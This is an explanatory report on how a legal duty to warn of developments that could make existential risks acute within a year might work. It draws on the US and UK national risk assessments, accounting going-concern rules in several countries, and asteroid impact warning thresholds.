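# Early warning duties for existential risks: reporting developments that could make a risk acute within a year

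## What a one-year warning duty would require, and what governments report today

An early warning duty is a legal obligation to report a potentially harmful development before any harm occurs. Parts of such a duty already operate in several fields. Company law, for example, has a test for threats to a firm's survival over the next twelve months. For existential risks, which threaten humanity as a whole, the duty would require a government, company or researcher to report anything that could make such a risk acute within a year. No known law or treaty imposes this duty. Governments instead rely on official risk assessments, and the American and British ones are the most relevant here.

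### Existential, standing and acute risk

Existential risk, in the broad sense, means a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. This definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His examples of permanent loss short of extinction include a misguided world government and a badly programmed superintelligence, according to *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a survey that Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) wrote at the research organisation RAND for the US government. The US Congress limited the term to outcomes that would result in human extinction in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. The RAND survey found disagreement even about what counts as extinction, with some research counting humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain. Global catastrophic risk is a wider category that includes events that would set civilisation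 back on a global scale without necessarily ending it. One paper for the United Nations disaster office set the threshold at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage.

*Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, argues that abstract and ambiguous definitions often mask moral and empirical assumptions, which then affect which risks get priority. Such definitions would also make a reporting duty hard to apply. Willis and colleagues concede that it is hard to know in advance whether humans would survive a given catastrophe or recover from it. A laboratory director required to report only extinction risks could therefore nearly always claim, in good faith, that the danger she saw fell short of that threshold.

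A standing risk is real but could not cause the catastrophe soon without some further development. It becomes acute when that development occurs. Depending on the definition, a risk is acute either once the means to cause the catastrophe exist (the "means" reading) or once its yearly probability passes a stated level, such as 1% (the "probability" reading).

Nuclear war pulls the two readings apart. If today's arsenals could end humanity at all, then on the means reading the risk has been acute for decades. A duty to report the change would have applied once, during the Cold War, and never again. On the probability reading the answer depends on whom one asks. The estimates that Willis and colleagues collected for a nuclear war this century run from negligible to more than 80%. Spread evenly over a hundred years, 80% comes to about 1.6% a year, so a 1% threshold would make the risk acute for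 the gloomiest forecasters and standing for the most relaxed, on the same evidence. (Those are odds of a war. The odds of extinction through war are lower.)

The better reading seems to depend on the hazard. Asteroids have always been there, but astronomers' estimates of the chance of an impact change from month to month. With engineered pathogens, an inspector can establish whether somebody has made one, but any figure for the yearly chance of its release would be close to a guess. No definition is settled in law or research, so a drafter has to choose one and state it.

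The UK government uses "acute" in yet another sense. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines an acute risk as a discrete, time-bound event that needs a sudden emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. A risk that threatens only one town can meet this definition.

### The parts of a warning duty

An early warning duty requires a report when a development could make an existential risk acute within a year. Incident reports and periodic assessments are easy to mistake for such warnings. Incident reports describe past events, and some laws on advanced AI already require them. Nobody would be left to file one after an extinction, so they help with existential risks only to the extent that smaller accidents come first. Periodic assessments review risks on a fixed schedule rather than in response to a development.

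Such a duty has eight parts that somebody has to fill in:

- Who owes it. This could be a ministry, a company, a laboratory or an individual researcher. Those nearest the evidence often have the most to lose by reporting it.
- The trigger, meaning the stated condition that makes a report compulsory. It can be a measurement that crosses a line, or an event such as the completion of a step in the laboratory.
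- The standard of belief. The law might require a report only from people who know that the trigger has occurred, or from anyone with reasonable grounds to suspect it, or from anyone who cannot rule it out. Each step down that ladder catches more real cases and produces more false alarms.
- The deadline, in hours or months, and the moment from which it runs.
- The recipient: a regulator, a minister, an international body or the public.
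- Secrecy. An explanation of how a risk could become acute may double as instructions for making it so, and a company will also want to protect its trade secrets.
- The penalty for silence, along with whatever protection the law gives to a person who reports in good faith and turns out to be wrong.
- The response. The recipient may have full discretion, or the warning may set off a pre-agreed response, an action fixed in advance that needs no fresh decision.

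The twelve-month horizon is a separate choice. Almost any active line of research might lead somewhere dangerous within five years, so a five-year duty would cover much of science. A month's notice would leave little time to do anything except prepare for the harm. A year is a compromise between the two, and it isn't based on a calculation.

### How many alarms would be real

Suppose a risk turns acute in one year out of fifty, and a reporting system catches 80% of those years but raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. In a thousand years, there would be 20 acute years, of which the system would catch 16 and miss four. In the other 980 years, there would be 49 false alarms. So 16 of the 65 alarms would be real, or about one in four.

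An alarm is still informative, even though about three in four are false. It raises the chance that the risk is turning acute from 2% to about 25%, so an official who dismisses it as probably false ignores a twelvefold rise in the danger. The absence of an alarm is informative too, since only four of the 935 years without one are acute, or about 0.4%.

The share of real alarms falls quickly as the risk gets rarer. Every row below assumes that the system catches 80% of acute years.

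| How often the risk turns acute | Real alarms, if 5% of ordinary years bring a false alarm | If 1% do | If 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year in 50 | 25% | 62% | 94% |
| 1 year in 500 | 3% | 14% | 62% |
| 1 year in 5,000 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 14% |

No one knows where existential risks fall in this table. The best-known estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord. *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach* (Ord 2021) repeats his figure of about a one in six chance of existential catastrophe from all causes over the next hundred years, or roughly one in 550 a year at a constant rate. Years of acute risk should be more common than catastrophes, since some of them will pass without disaster, but for any single hazard the middle row looks more realistic than the top one.

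Better detection only slightly raises the share of alarms that are real. In the one-in-fifty example, catching every acute year would raise that share from 25% to 29%, while cutting false alarms from 5% of ordinary years to 1% would raise it from 25% to 62%. A drafter who wants people to believe the alarms should therefore work on the trigger and the standard of belief before paying for more watchers.

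Nobody could learn the 80% and 5% figures from experience, because at those rates an alarm would come about every fifteen years and a real one about every sixty. The figures would have to come from fields where alarms are common enough to count, and those fields differ from extinction risks in ways that may matter.

### When a warning pays

The usual rule is that a warning is worth issuing when the probability that the danger is real, multiplied by the loss the warning could avoid, exceeds the cost of warning. For example, an alarm might have a one in four chance of being real and require a response costing £100 million. The warning would be worth issuing if it averted more than £400 million of damage when the danger was real, even though three out of four such alarms would be false.

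Under this rule, a warning is worth only the losses it helps people avoid, so one that nobody can act on is worth nothing, however large the disaster. Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to prevent a supervolcano from erupting, so a year's notice of an eruption would be worth only what evacuation and other preparations could save.

The rule works badly when the loss is extinction. Suppose a warning and the response to it would do as much harm as a thousand deaths, and together would be certain to prevent the catastrophe. With about eight billion people alive, the rule requires a warning at any probability above one in eight million. Many philosophers would count future people as well, and Willis and colleagues cite an estimate of perhaps 80 trillion of them, which lowers the threshold to one in 80 billion. No one can tell a one in 80 billion chance from a one in 8 billion chance.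 Many laboratories would have something to report under such a standard, and the rule would no longer separate serious warnings from trivial ones.

Some utilitarians accept that tiny probabilities of extinction deserve enormous weight. Bostrom has argued that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind. The political scientist Joseph Nye objected that such reasoning sets up a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". Other critics fear that it diverts money and attention from people already being harmed. Theories based on rights or social contracts avoid the problem, but Willis and colleagues note that these theories do not typically use expected values, which makes them less clear about which policies should come first.

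Estimates of probability are no more reliable than estimates of loss. Willis and colleagues chose not to build their assessment around probabilities, partly because there is so little evidence for estimating them. Multiplying an unknown probability by a nearly unlimited loss can produce an expected loss large enough to justify almost any measure.

The rule still gives sensible answers when the decision is only whether to tell someone, because a confidential letter to a regulator takes little effort and a modest chance of serious danger justifies it. The problems arise with highly disruptive responses, such as closing an industry. This is a reason to require less evidence for a report than for the action that follows it, and to define the trigger as an observable fact, so that laboratory staff don't have to estimate the value of humanity's future before deciding whether to report.

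### The American assessment, every ten years

The closest American law to a one-year warning duty is the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which Congress passed as part of the defence authorisation act for 2023. An earlier Senate version, which the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs described in *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), would have had the President set up an interagency committee. The enacted text, now in the U.S. Code, assigns the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency. They had to report to Congress within a year of 23 December 2022 and must report again every ten years after that.

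Each report must contain expert estimates of cumulative catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. It must also list the possible threats, including very unlikely ones, and forecast whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years, and why. The Act specifies who must submit the report, which committees of Congress receive it and when it is due.

The reporting provisions do not require the Secretary to go back to Congress early if one of the risks changes character partway through the cycle, for example in the fourth year. They also do not require companies or researchers to tell the Secretary anything. The Secretary must regularly consult experts while preparing the report, and an expert could volunteer the news then.

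Another provision of the Act comes closer to a warning. It calls for a strategy to protect civilians in a catastrophe, and that strategy must describe "readiness alerts" to the public in periods of elevated threat. But the Act's list of definitions does not include "elevated threat". The alerts also carry information from officials to citizens, whereas the hard part of a one-year duty is getting information to officials.

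The first report came out in late October 2024, about ten months after its deadline, according to Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024). In it, Willis and colleagues covered AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They judged that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the coming decade. They attributed the increases to human activity and found the natural hazards steady or declining. They estimated that a supereruption occurs about once in 15,000 years. For AI, they were too uncertain to give the size of the change with any confidence.

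Willis and colleagues conducted a structured search of unclassified, nonsensitive literature. This is a reasonable way to describe what the world knows about six hazards, but it cannot detect a result that a laboratory is withholding or a capability that a company is still testing, which are the developments a one-year duty would be meant to catch. They note that the risk of nuclear war can change rapidly because human decisions influence it. A report every ten years is poorly suited to measuring such a risk.

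### The British assessment, updated as needed

The UK government maintains a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes an external version, most recently the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July. The Cabinet Office describes the process in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). A lead department for each risk estimates its impact and its likelihood over the next two to five years, and expert panels with independent chairs review the result. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious threats, because these can change much more quickly.

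The UK government used to publish its *National Risk Register* in widely spaced editions. With the 2025 edition, officials moved to what they call a dynamic process, in which they can update a risk as often as the evidence warrants. The COBR Directorate, a unit that also runs crisis response, monitors the risks continuously.

This addresses much of the complaint against fixed cycles, since a British official who learned in March that a danger had changed would not have to wait for the next edition. Still, the decision to reassess seems to remain a matter of judgement, and no stated condition compels it. The risk owners are also all departments or other government organisations, so a private laboratory's knowledge enters the assessment only through consultation, if at all.

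The register also leaves out extreme scenarios. Each entry describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which officials write after discounting highly unlikely variations. This is sensible for planning hospital beds, but it excludes most of what matters for existential risk. The likelihood scale also obscures extreme risks, because its lowest band covers everything below 0.2% over the assessment period. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million over a century, or one in 20 million over five years. That chance could grow almost 40,000-fold and still be in the lowest band.

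The UK government covers AI mostly in a separate document from its risk register. It distinguishes acute risks from chronic ones, which are long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life, and it classes AI as chronic, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 such risks, and the foreword says a new one will follow before the end of the current Parliament. In early 2026, the Cabinet Office minister, Dan Jarvis, was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. He replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the government keeps all the register's risks under review and already treats the challenges of AI as a chronic risk. The guide to the July edition still classes AI as chronic.

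In its chronic analysis, the government warns that slow risks can make sudden ones more likely and more serious. The owners of acute risks must now give evidence of how chronic risks contribute to them each time the register is updated. This requirement is the closest British practice comes to asking when a chronic risk might turn acute. It suits risks like climate change, which gradually makes severe weather worse, but it suits AI less well if the danger is an abrupt loss of control, because that would be a sudden event arising from a risk that officials have classed as gradual.

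### Ord's proposals of 2021

Ord wrote his paper for the British government during the Covid-19 pandemic, and much of it concerns failures to look ahead. He reprints a critique by Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who pointed out that the last national register before the pandemic listed a death toll of up to 100 for emerging infectious diseases. Ord adds that officials put volcanic ash on the register in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011, although evidence from the 1700s was already available.

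He proposes adapting the "three lines of defence" that banks and other firms use. Eight small units inside departments would handle extreme risks day to day, including one for AI that would track technical progress. A chief risk officer would assign each risk to a minister and hold that minister to account. An independent National Extreme Risks Institute, with a staff of 13, would audit the work from outside government. The scheme would cost £8.26 million a year.

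The chief risk officer is the valuable part of Ord's proposal for a warning duty. Reports need to go to someone who is senior enough to act and who does not answer only to the people the news would embarrass. Ord has the officer also report to the head of the institute for much the same reason. But he does not require anyone to tell the officer when a risk changes.

Ord ends the paper by urging Britain to lead calls for a Treaty on the Risks to the Future of Humanity, with UN Security Council resolutions to put it on a firm legal footing. He credits the idea to the barrister Guglielmo Verdirame and suggests Australia, Japan and New Zealand as early partners. The treaty would provide a framework for "identifying and addressing" such risks, but the description includes no duty on states to report. Negotiators might well have read one into "identifying", but the proposal doesn't specify who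 would have to tell whom, or how soon.

### What a slow cycle misses

Suppose that insiders can see a dangerous development coming twelve months before it makes a risk acute, and that it is equally likely to arise at any time. A report published every ten years would then have a one in ten chance of appearing in those twelve months, and one published every two years would have an even chance. The chance that the report would cover the development is lower, because reports take time to write. The first American report appeared about 22 months after the Act became law, so it could easily have omitted a development from the last months of that period.

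Long averages also obscure short rises in risk. A yearly probability of 0.1% adds up to about 3% over thirty years. If it jumped to 2% for a single year and then fell back, the risk in that year would be twenty times the normal level, but the thirty-year figure would rise only to 4.8%. A shift of that size would probably go unnoticed among expert estimates for nuclear war, which range from negligible to more than 80%.

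Slow assessments have merits. The American Act requires officials to record unlikely threats that daily government business would otherwise crowd out, and a report on a fixed schedule cannot tire its readers with false alarms. For some hazards, the gap between editions may not matter much. Political timetables do not affect supervolcanoes, and astronomers keep watching the sky between reports. The gap is more serious in AI and parts of biology, where private organisations hold the evidence and it changes within months. The next American assessment of both is due in December 2033.

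## Company law: reporting threats to a firm's survival in the next twelve months

Each time American managers issue accounts, they must assess whether their firm can survive another year. Listed companies do this every quarter, whereas the American assessment of catastrophic risks happens every ten years. Accountants call a business that can be expected to carry on a "going concern", and the rules on reporting doubts about whether a firm is one are the closest existing model of a one-year warning duty.

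### The American test

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, created the test in a 2014 update, ASU 2014-15. The test is now in the accounting code as ASC 205-40. Before the update, only auditors had rules on when to raise doubts about a firm's survival, and practice varied. The FASB made management responsible for the first assessment. *Heads Up — FASB issues ASU on going concern*, a guide by Mosco and Crowley for the accountancy firm Deloitte, describes how the test works.

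Managers first assess the firm's position without counting on any rescue plan. They consider everything they know on the day the accounts come out, plus anything they could learn without undue cost and effort. The FASB lists typical signs of trouble, such as repeated losses, a loan default, suppliers refusing their usual credit, a strike, the loss of a main customer or an uninsured flood. None of these is a trigger by itself, so managers have to judge whether all of them together make it probable that the firm will be unable to pay its debts as they fall due within a year after the accounts come out. If so, there is "substantial doubt" about the firm's survival.

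The standard of belief is therefore "probable", meaning that the event is likely to occur, as Morgan Lewis' *FASB Defines Management's Going Concern Assessment and Disclosure Responsibilities* (2014) explains. The FASB gave no percentage for it. Some commenters on its draft put "probable" above 70%, whereas one academic study had found that auditors at the time used "substantial doubt" to mean a likelihood between 50% and 70%. Mosco and Crowley warned that the new test could therefore lead to fewer disclosures than the old practice.

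Once they have found substantial doubt, managers may consider whether their plans remove it. A plan counts only if management or the board approved it before the accounts came out. It must also be probable that the firm will carry out the plan effectively, and probable that doing so will deal with the problem within the year. If "probable" means 70%, a plan that only just passes both tests has a 49% chance of working, because the two probabilities multiply. By the same measure, the firm was at least 70% likely to default without the plan, so its risk of default with the plan could still be anywhere from about a third to a half.

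The last step is disclosure. If a firm's plans fail the test, it must state that there is substantial doubt and describe the causes and what management intends to do. If the plans pass, the firm must still disclose the conditions that raised the doubt and the plans that removed it, as Posner (2014) stresses in a note for the law firm Cooley. If the doubt later disappears, the firm has to explain how.

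The test requires firms to disclose doubts even when they believe they have resolved them. This may be its most useful feature for other fields, because people inside an organisation tend to believe in their own remedies, and disclosure lets outsiders judge those remedies. The test still leaves a gap, because the rules require no disclosure short of substantial doubt. A firm that puts its chance of default at 40% does not have to report it.

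A fixed horizon also shapes companies' plans. In October 2026, auditors in Singapore, which has its own rules, warned that NoonTalk Media might not be able to continue in business. Its debts exceeded its assets by about 2.9 million Singapore dollars. According to The Straits Times' *NoonTalk needs continued financial support from CEO Dasmond Koh, auditors warn*, the chief executive promised in writing to support the company for twelve months from the day the company published the warning. The promise covers exactly the period of a one-year test and leaves open what happens afterwards.

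### The auditor's separate duty

American auditors must form their own view of whether the firm can survive. For listed companies, the rules are in *AS 2415*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates their auditors. An auditor who still has substantial doubt after examining management's plans must say so in a paragraph directly after the opinion on the accounts. The auditor may not make this statement conditional, for example by writing that there will be substantial doubt "unless" the company finds new money, because a reader could take that as no warning.

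In other respects the auditor's duty is weaker than management's. Auditors need not design procedures specifically to look for threats to survival, since the results of the ordinary audit should be enough. They are not responsible for predicting the future, and the PCAOB cautions readers not to take the absence of a warning as assurance that the company will survive.

The two duties also cover different periods. If a company's financial year ends on 31 December and it issues its accounts on 15 March, management must look ahead to 15 March of the following year, but the auditor's period ends two and a half months earlier, on 31 December. A large loan due in the February between those dates would fall within management's period but not the auditor's. The FASB did not expect this to make a practical difference, and assumed that auditors would raise a doubt whenever management did.

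A company's managers and its auditor do not always both warn that it may fail. The managers of the retailer Sears disclosed substantial doubt about its ability to stay in business, but its auditor, Deloitte, issued a standard opinion without a warning, and Sears later went bankrupt. Portland State University's *New Study Highlights Practical Implications of ASC 205-40 for Auditors* gives the case as an example of how the separate rules for managers and auditors can confuse readers. The audit regulator, the PCAOB, is considering amendments that would coordinate the two sets of rules better, according to its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*.

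Many other countries follow the international standard, ISA 570, and a stricter version is about to take effect. The IAASB (2025), the board that sets international auditing standards, revised it after corporate failures had raised questions about what auditors were doing. The new version applies to audits of financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so for most companies the first accounts under it will be those for 2027. It makes three changes that matter here:

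- Auditors must evaluate an assessment that covers at least twelve months from the day the company approves its accounts. If management has used a different period, they must ask for an extension.
- Auditors must test whether management has both the intent and the ability to carry out its plans, according to a fact sheet from the IAASB.
- They must check management's judgements for signs of bias, as the training provider Accounting Academy notes.

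The first change stops companies from shortening the warning period by publishing late, as companies in trouble often do. When the twelve months run from the balance-sheet date, any delay in publishing uses up part of them.

### Germany: a duty to watch, and a duty to act

Section 91(2) of the German Stock Corporation Act requires the board of a stock corporation to set up a monitoring system that detects early any developments that could threaten the company's existence. Section 1 of the StaRUG, a restructuring law in force since 2021, places a similar duty on the managers of all companies with limited liability. They must watch continuously for such developments, not only when the accounts are prepared, and take suitable countermeasures, as PwC's *Geschäftsleiterpflichten nach § 1 StaRUG* sets out. They must also report at once to whatever body supervises them, such as a supervisory board.

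Section 1 may have changed less than it seems to. PwC's *Pflicht zur Krisenfrüherkennung für die Geschäftsleitung* argues that it mostly clarifies duties managers already had. The section also gives little detail. In February 2025 the German institute of auditors adopted a draft standard on how managers should detect a crisis early, but its standards do not bind managers directly, according to Baker McKenzie's *Basic information on Section 1 StaRUG*. A duty to watch for anything that might threaten the firm is broader than the American test, and it is harder to tell when someone has broken it.

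Under section 19 of Germany's Insolvency Code, a company is "over-indebted" when its assets no longer cover its debts, unless it is more likely than not to keep operating for the next twelve months. The managers of an over-indebted company have at most six weeks to file for insolvency, and those who fail to file can go to prison. An unfavourable forecast for a company whose debts exceed its assets therefore triggers a response required by law, whereas an American firm in the same position only has to disclose its situation.

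German law also reverses the burden: managers of a company with more debts than assets must file for insolvency unless the company is more likely than not to survive the next year. They must therefore file if it has a 60% chance of failing within that year. In the United States, managers of the same company need not disclose anything if "probable" failure means a chance of more than 70%.

Lawmakers can relax a strict trigger under pressure, as Germany's did when energy prices rose sharply after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Managers could no longer forecast a full year with any confidence, and many sound businesses risked failing the test. Parliament therefore cut the forecast period to four months from November 2022 until the end of 2023. This was probably sensible for those firms, but it shortened the required forecast at a time when the future was unusually uncertain.

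### France: an alert in four steps

French law relies on the auditor, who has to raise the alarm during the year if necessary and take it to more powerful people for as long as the response falls short. In a public limited company the procedure has four steps:

1. The auditor finds facts likely to compromise the company's continued operation and informs the chair of the board, who has fifteen days to reply.
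2. If the chair does not reply, or the reply is not reassuring, the auditor asks in writing for the whole board to discuss the matter, and sends a copy of the request to the president of the commercial court.
3. If the board does not meet, or its decisions leave the danger in place, the auditor writes a special report and the shareholders meet to consider it.
4. If their decisions are inadequate as well, the auditor reports this to the president of the court, who can summon the managers.

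Since a 2021 reform, an auditor who considers the matter urgent and management's response inadequate can go to the court after the first step. The law also protects auditors from liability for disclosures they make under this duty.

The first step is easy to take, because the auditor needs only facts that are likely to endanger the company and tells only the chair. Each later step involves more people and comes after someone has had a chance to fix the problem. The American test, by contrast, has a single threshold for telling the whole market, which may be one reason the threshold is so high.

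### How often the warnings are right

*Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty* (Carson, Fargher and colleagues, 2013) reviews decades of research on auditors' warnings. Across the American studies, only about 10% to 20% of the companies that received a warning failed in the following year, somewhat worse than the one in four in the previous section's worked example. Of the companies that did go bankrupt, about 40% to 50% had received no warning in their last audit report.

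Not all the warnings given to those surviving companies were false alarms. Geiger, Gold and Wallage (2021), in *Auditing Going Concern Uncertainty*, a follow-up review of 172 studies, point out that auditors report doubt about a company's survival and do not predict its failure. A company that receives a warning, raises new money and survives has used the warning well. The share of false alarms must therefore be lower than 80% to 90%, but it is hard to say how much lower because nobody can observe what the same companies would have done without a warning.

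Figures from the Netherlands look worse, partly because of how they were counted. In *Accountability under pressure*, Bosman identified 572 organisations that went bankrupt between 2012 and 2020 and had been subject to a compulsory audit. Only 62 had filed an audit opinion for the last year before bankruptcy, and 39 of those opinions (63%) contained no warning. Bosman also compared 2,716 warnings from 2012 to 2018 with later bankruptcies and found that more than 99% of the warned organisations had not gone bankrupt within twelve months.

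For that last figure, Bosman counted the twelve months from the balance-sheet date, and the failing companies that published accounts typically took about ten months to do so. A bankruptcy therefore usually counted only if it came within roughly two months of publication. The share that failed rises to 4.5% over 24 months from the balance-sheet date and 7.8% over 36 months. These shares are still low, but the rate of over 99% reflects the short counting period more than the performance of Dutch auditors.

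The warnings did help to predict bankruptcy. Within the same twelve months, bankruptcy followed 0.74% of opinions with a warning and about 0.03% of those without one, a ratio of roughly 25 to one. *Financial regulation and bankruptcy prediction*, published in December 2025, likewise concludes that auditors' warnings improve forecasts of default, especially for companies that few analysts follow.

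A shock that hits many companies at once can trigger so many warnings that they become less useful for telling the weak companies from the rest. About 3% of Dutch audit opinions contained a warning in 2019. The share rose to more than 10% in 2020, most likely because of Covid-19, but Dutch bankruptcies fell that year from 3,209 to 2,703, probably because government support kept many companies alive. Each auditor may still have had good reason for doubt.

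In Britain, the Audit Reform Lab, a think tank at the University of Sheffield, examined the 250 largest listed companies that collapsed between 2010 and 2022. It reports in *Auditors failed to warn about 3 out of 4 largest 250 publicly traded companies* that three in four audit reports from the year before the collapse gave no warning. The group campaigns for tougher regulation, but its figure is not far from Bosman's 63%. Because the sample contains only failed companies, it can't be used to estimate how many false alarms a lower threshold for warnings would have caused.

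Some misses are unavoidable, since a company can lose its main customer the day after the audit ends. Others probably reflect auditors' incentives. Geiger and colleagues note that an auditor who stays silent before a failure can face lawsuits and a damaged reputation, but that clients who receive a warning and survive are significantly more likely to change auditor. The auditor loses the client soon after giving the warning, but faces a lawsuit for staying silent only if the company fails. Regulators do little to offset this incentive, at least in Britain, where the Audit Reform Lab found that fines for poor audits averaged 0.16% of the largest firms' revenue. Bloomberg Law's *UK Groups Warn Axing Audit Reform Risks More Corporate Collapses* (2026) reported that the British government, which had promised reform since the contractor Carillion collapsed in 2018, dropped its plans in January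 2026 because of the cost to companies. The audit regulator still went ahead with its own revised going-concern standard, according to the CAQ (2026), an American association of audit firms.

Auditors also overlook evidence that other people have. *Social media, firm distress, and going concern opinions* used machine learning to measure how pessimistic online posts about a company were. Pessimism strongly predicted failure, even after allowing for market signals such as bets against the company's shares, but it was largely unrelated to whether the auditor had issued a warning. If only one kind of insider has a duty to report, the reports will leave out what customers, staff and rivals can see.

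Missing reports were a warning sign in the Dutch data as well. About four in five of the bankrupt organisations filed nothing for their final year, compared with one in ten for the year before and one in twenty-five for the year before that. A regulator who treated a missing report as an alarm would have identified many more of them than one who read only the reports that arrived.

### Whether a warning causes the failure it predicts

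Managers often object that a public warning will itself cause the company to fail. This is plausible, because suppliers who read the warning may demand cash in advance, banks may refuse to renew loans and customers may leave. Several of these reactions are on the FASB's list of signs of distress, so a warning can help produce the evidence that justifies it. Earlier research, summarised by Bosman, often found that share prices fell after a warning.

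Share prices would fall after a warning even if it only told investors something true. Studies that find more bankruptcies among warned companies are similarly hard to interpret, because auditors warn the companies in the worst condition, sometimes based on private information. A fair test would compare equally weak companies with and without warnings, but researchers can only approximate that with public accounts.

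Bosman argues that the fear that warnings cause bankruptcies is exaggerated, since about 92% of the Dutch companies that received one had not gone bankrupt three years after the balance-sheet date. Even if warnings had caused every later bankruptcy, they would have led to the failure of fewer than 8% of the companies warned. But warnings could still have caused a large share of those bankruptcies, and the figure does not count companies that survived on worse terms, with more expensive loans or fewer staff.

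The evidence seems to favour Bosman on the size of the self-fulfilling effect, but managers and auditors still act on their fear of it. Only 29% of the accounts that Dutch companies adopted for the year before bankruptcy mentioned any specific risk to survival. Deloitte privately warned the managers of Mexx, a fashion company, in June 2014, more than eight months before its bankruptcy. After that, the company filed only unaudited accounts for 2013, so creditors who relied on the public register never saw the warning. Warning managers privately first, as in France, reduces the risk of a self-fulfilling warning, but only if somebody can take the matter further when the managers do nothing.

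### Where the comparison with extinction fails

Companies fail often enough for auditors to check their past judgements against what happened to their clients. The Netherlands alone had more than 44,000 bankruptcies in the nine years that Bosman studied. Nobody has a comparable record for extinction. Auditors still miss between two-fifths and three-quarters of failures, depending on the study, so people assessing extinction risks without such a record should expect to do worse.

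The American standard of belief would also be useless if a drafter copied it unchanged. A duty to report once extinction within a year was "probable" would apply only when the chance passed 50% or 70%, when there might be little left to do. A sensible threshold would have to be far lower, perhaps 1% or less, and people are much worse at telling 1% from 0.1% than at telling a likely default from an unlikely one.

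Debts have amounts and due dates, so a finance director can add up what the company owes over the next twelve months and compare it with the cash she expects to have. A laboratory director has no such schedule for a scientific advance, which may take three months or ten years. The twelve-month horizon works in accounting largely because loans, budgets and accounts already run on yearly cycles.

Finally, a warning is valuable to a company's creditors and shareholders even when nobody can save the company. They can stop lending, ask for security or sell their shares, and if the company fails anyway, a court divides what is left. An existential risk threatens everyone, so nobody can protect themselves in the same way.

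## Asteroids: published thresholds and the 2024 YR4 alert

Astronomers have a numerical threshold for asteroid warnings, whereas auditors must judge whether a firm's failure is "probable" under accounting rules that don't tie the word to a number. When the chance that an asteroid larger than 10 metres will hit Earth passes 1%, an international network warns the United Nations. It first did so in January 2025, for the asteroid 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres across, large enough to wreck a city but too small to threaten humanity. Astronomers would use the same telescopes, calculations and thresholds for an asteroid that could threaten humanity.

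### How astronomers calculate the chance of an impact

Survey telescopes photograph the sky repeatedly, and software picks out points of light that move against the stars. Observatories send their positions to the Minor Planet Center, a clearing house in Massachusetts, which lists new objects on a public page so that other observers can check them. With several positions, astronomers can fit an orbit. But each position has a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit the data. *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements*, a 2010 paper, describes this range of possible orbits as an uncertainty region.

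Three centres, one at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and two in Italy, project an asteroid's possible orbits up to a century ahead. The impact probability is roughly the share of those orbits that hit Earth, with better-fitting orbits counting for more. The centres recalculate it whenever new positions arrive. Old photographs can also help, because positions spread over a longer period make the orbit more certain. In December 2004, the chance that the asteroid Apophis would hit Earth in 2029 reached almost 3%. The alert ended within days, after astronomers found Apophis in images taken three months before its discovery, as Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues recount in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026).

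### Who warns whom, and when

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) were both set up in 2014 on the recommendation of a UN team. IAWN, which NASA coordinates, links observatories and the centres that calculate orbits. It had 61 signatories from 28 countries in February 2025 (IAWN, 2025). SMPAG, which the European Space Agency (ESA) chairs, brings together space agencies that could send a spacecraft to study or deflect an asteroid. The two bodies published three thresholds in their *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017).

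| Action | Chance of impact | Size | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Above 1% | Above 10 m | No limit |
| Preparations on the ground begin | Above 10% | Above 20 m | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning space missions | Above 1% | Above 50 m | Within 50 years |

IAWN and SMPAG chose 1% as a compromise between alarming people too often and warning them too late, and because they thought the public and governments could understand the figure. Preparations on the ground begin only at 10% because they depend on working out which places lie under the asteroid's possible path. The 20-metre limit reflects the damage at Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013, when an asteroid about 18 metres across exploded in the air. Missions have the longest horizon because they can take decades to prepare and carry out.

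These thresholds are not legally binding. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, describes the mission-planning threshold as guidance. NASA's policy directive comes closer to a duty because it requires the agency's planetary defence office to notify other parts of the US government, although the office has broad discretion over when to do so.

The 1% threshold is the same for a 15-metre rock as for a 10-kilometre one, which is hard to justify for existential risk. A 0.9% chance of an impact that would kill everyone means more than 70 million expected deaths, yet IAWN would not be required to issue a warning. This may matter little in practice, because the centres publish much smaller probabilities on their websites.

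### The Torino scale

The Torino scale combines the likelihood of an impact and the damage it would do into a whole number from 0 to 10. The International Astronomical Union adopted it in 1999, mainly to help astronomers communicate with the public. NASA describes level 0 as effectively no hazard and level 1 as a routine discovery. Levels 2 to 4 deserve astronomers' attention, and level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. Levels 5 to 7 are serious but uncertain threats, and levels 8 to 10 are certain collisions. Only levels 6, 7 and 10 involve a global catastrophe.

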